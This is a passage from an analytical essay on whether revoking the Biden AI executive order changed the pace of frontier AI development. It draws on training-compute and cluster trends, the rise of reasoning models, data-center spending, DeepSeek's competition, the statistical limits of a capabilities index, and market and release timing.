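A developer that no longer had to report large training runs might have started making them larger. Epoch estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown by a factor of four to five each year over the long run. Grok 3, which xAI trained mainly while the order applied, used about 20 times as much compute as GPT-4 had 23 months earlier. That is growth by a factor of about 4.7 each year, in line with the trend.

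Growth in training compute seems to have slowed just after revocation. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used only about a quarter more compute than Grok 3 had five months earlier, and Epoch thinks GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. These are rough estimates for a handful of models, so the slowdown may not be real. Still, Chilson's argument about the reporting threshold implies that a burst of larger training runs should have followed revocation, and these estimates don't show one.

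Clusters followed a similar path. Epoch found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months from 2019 to early 2025. At that rate, the largest would have roughly tripled in performance during the order's 448 days. Colossus had about four times as many chips as each of the clusters Meta had announced six months earlier, so recorded growth in 2024 was at least that fast.

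Clusters are a poor guide to the effect of revocation. A company has to secure land, electricity and chips well in advance, often a year or more before a large site opens. Most of the capacity that opened in 2025 therefore reflects decisions made in 2024, when the order was in force and nobody knew who would win the election. The clusters of 2026 would show an effect more clearly, but by then other forces had grown much stronger.

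### Other reasons for a change in pace

Developers found a new way to improve their models while the order was in force. OpenAI's o1 was an early "reasoning model", which learns by trial and error to work through a long series of steps before answering. This training can raise scores in mathematics and programming without a much larger initial training run. Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of these models, although OpenAI released the first of them to the public in September 2024, five months after the date Epoch gives for the acceleration.

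Spending on data centers also rose steeply. The Financial Times put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at $246 billion in 2024, up 63 percent on 2023. Mint reported in February 2026 that the total for 2025 had exceeded $400 billion, which would be a further rise of at least 63 percent. The two counts may define spending slightly differently, but nothing in them suggests that the companies had been holding back in 2024. Much of the money went into cloud services for other customers, so the totals are a better measure of the industry's confidence than of the size of any one developer's training run.

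DeepSeek released R1 on the day the order was revoked, and the model came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. This increased competition from China gave American developers a strong reason to hurry in the following months, whatever the White House did.

Better methods, more money and closer competition would all tend to raise the pace after January 2025, so they are more likely to make revocation look helpful when it wasn't than to hide a real benefit. Revocation could still have had a hidden benefit if progress was becoming harder for other reasons. The disappointing training runs of late 2024 suggest that simply making models larger was bringing smaller gains. If so, the pace might have fallen in 2025 had the order remained, and revocation might have helped keep it level. The index cannot rule this out because it records only what happened.

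### How small an effect the index could detect

At 15 points a year, a delay of two weeks is worth about 0.6 points:

15 × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.6.

Epoch's own revisions to its index are nearly as large. It scored o1 at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, a difference equal to about ten days of progress.

If the order delayed frontier models by a fixed amount and developers made up the lost time after revocation, the record in January 2025 would have been unusually low compared with a steady climb from signing to September 2026. A straight line from 125.8 to 167 passes through 143.6 on the day of revocation. The record that day was 142.7, about 22 days behind the line. With the other score for o1, the gap is 32 days.

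It would be wrong to conclude that the order cost developers three or four weeks. If each of the three scores has a standard error of one point, which is an assumption, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(1² + 0.57² + 0.43²) ≈ 1.2 points.

The two smaller numbers reflect how much each end of the line affects its height at revocation. The gap of 0.9 points is smaller than this error, so chance could easily produce it. A gap would have to reach about 2.5 points, which corresponds to a delay of about two months, to be distinguishable from chance by the usual threshold of two standard errors.

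In practice the limit is even higher. The record changes only when a company releases a better model, so it can be months out of date, as it was at signing. Counting from release dates, o1 falls 3.6 points below the line, nearly four months behind, even though much of the slow period came before the order. Because a reasonable change of method can move the result from three weeks to four months, the result can't support a claim about a delay of a few weeks.

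| Delay to the frontier | Effect on the record at 15 points a year | Could the index detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.1 points | No |
| 2 weeks | 0.6 points | No |
| 1 month | 1.2 points | No |
| 3 months | 3.7 points | Perhaps |
| 6 months | 7.4 points | Probably |

The test is therefore useful only against the strongest claims. If the order had paralyzed the industry, developers would have set few records in 2024 and many in early 2025, and the index shows no such pattern. The index cannot detect small delays, such as a safety team spending a week on a questionnaire. It also follows only the leading model, so the record would have been the same if the order had slowed the third or fourth developer but not the leader.

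### Investors and developers

No published study seems to have measured how investors or frontier developers responded to the signing or the revocation. Share prices would be a poor measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares at either date, and the paperwork was far too cheap to affect the value of Google or Meta. One percent of Nvidia's market value in January 2025 was more than 20,000 times the $1.5 million that the draft rule might have cost all developers combined in a year. Only fear of licensing, or relief when that threat disappeared, could have moved share prices noticeably.

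On the day Biden signed the order, shares of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose 1.6 percent and the S&P 500 rose 1.2 percent. Nvidia's investors evidently did not panic, but one day's prices are weak evidence, and the White House had told the press about the order in advance.

The day of revocation is even less informative. US stock markets were closed for a public holiday, and the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier. The next day, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. On January 27, alarm about DeepSeek cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion. A study of the revocation's effect would have to separate it from the effects of both events.

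The timing of model releases gives the critics' case only superficial support. Between January 31 and February 27, 2025, American developers released o3-mini, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. However, OpenAI had announced on December 20 that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so its schedule predated the revocation. OpenAI had also said that the full o3 would follow shortly afterwards, but it did not release that model until mid-April, after the reporting duty had ended.

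No developer appears to have said that it trained or released a model sooner because the order was gone. Altman came closest a week after revocation, when he wrote that "we will pull up some releases", but he was responding to DeepSeek, whose R1 model he praised and whose competition he welcomed.

Altman had also thanked Trump at the White House when the companies announced Stargate, saying they could not have done it without him. He did not mention Biden's order. Construction at the project's first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in June 2024, while the order was in force.

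The new administration received more than 10,000 comments when it asked for advice on its AI action plan in early 2025. In its comment, Anthropic asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the testing agreements companies had signed with the institute.
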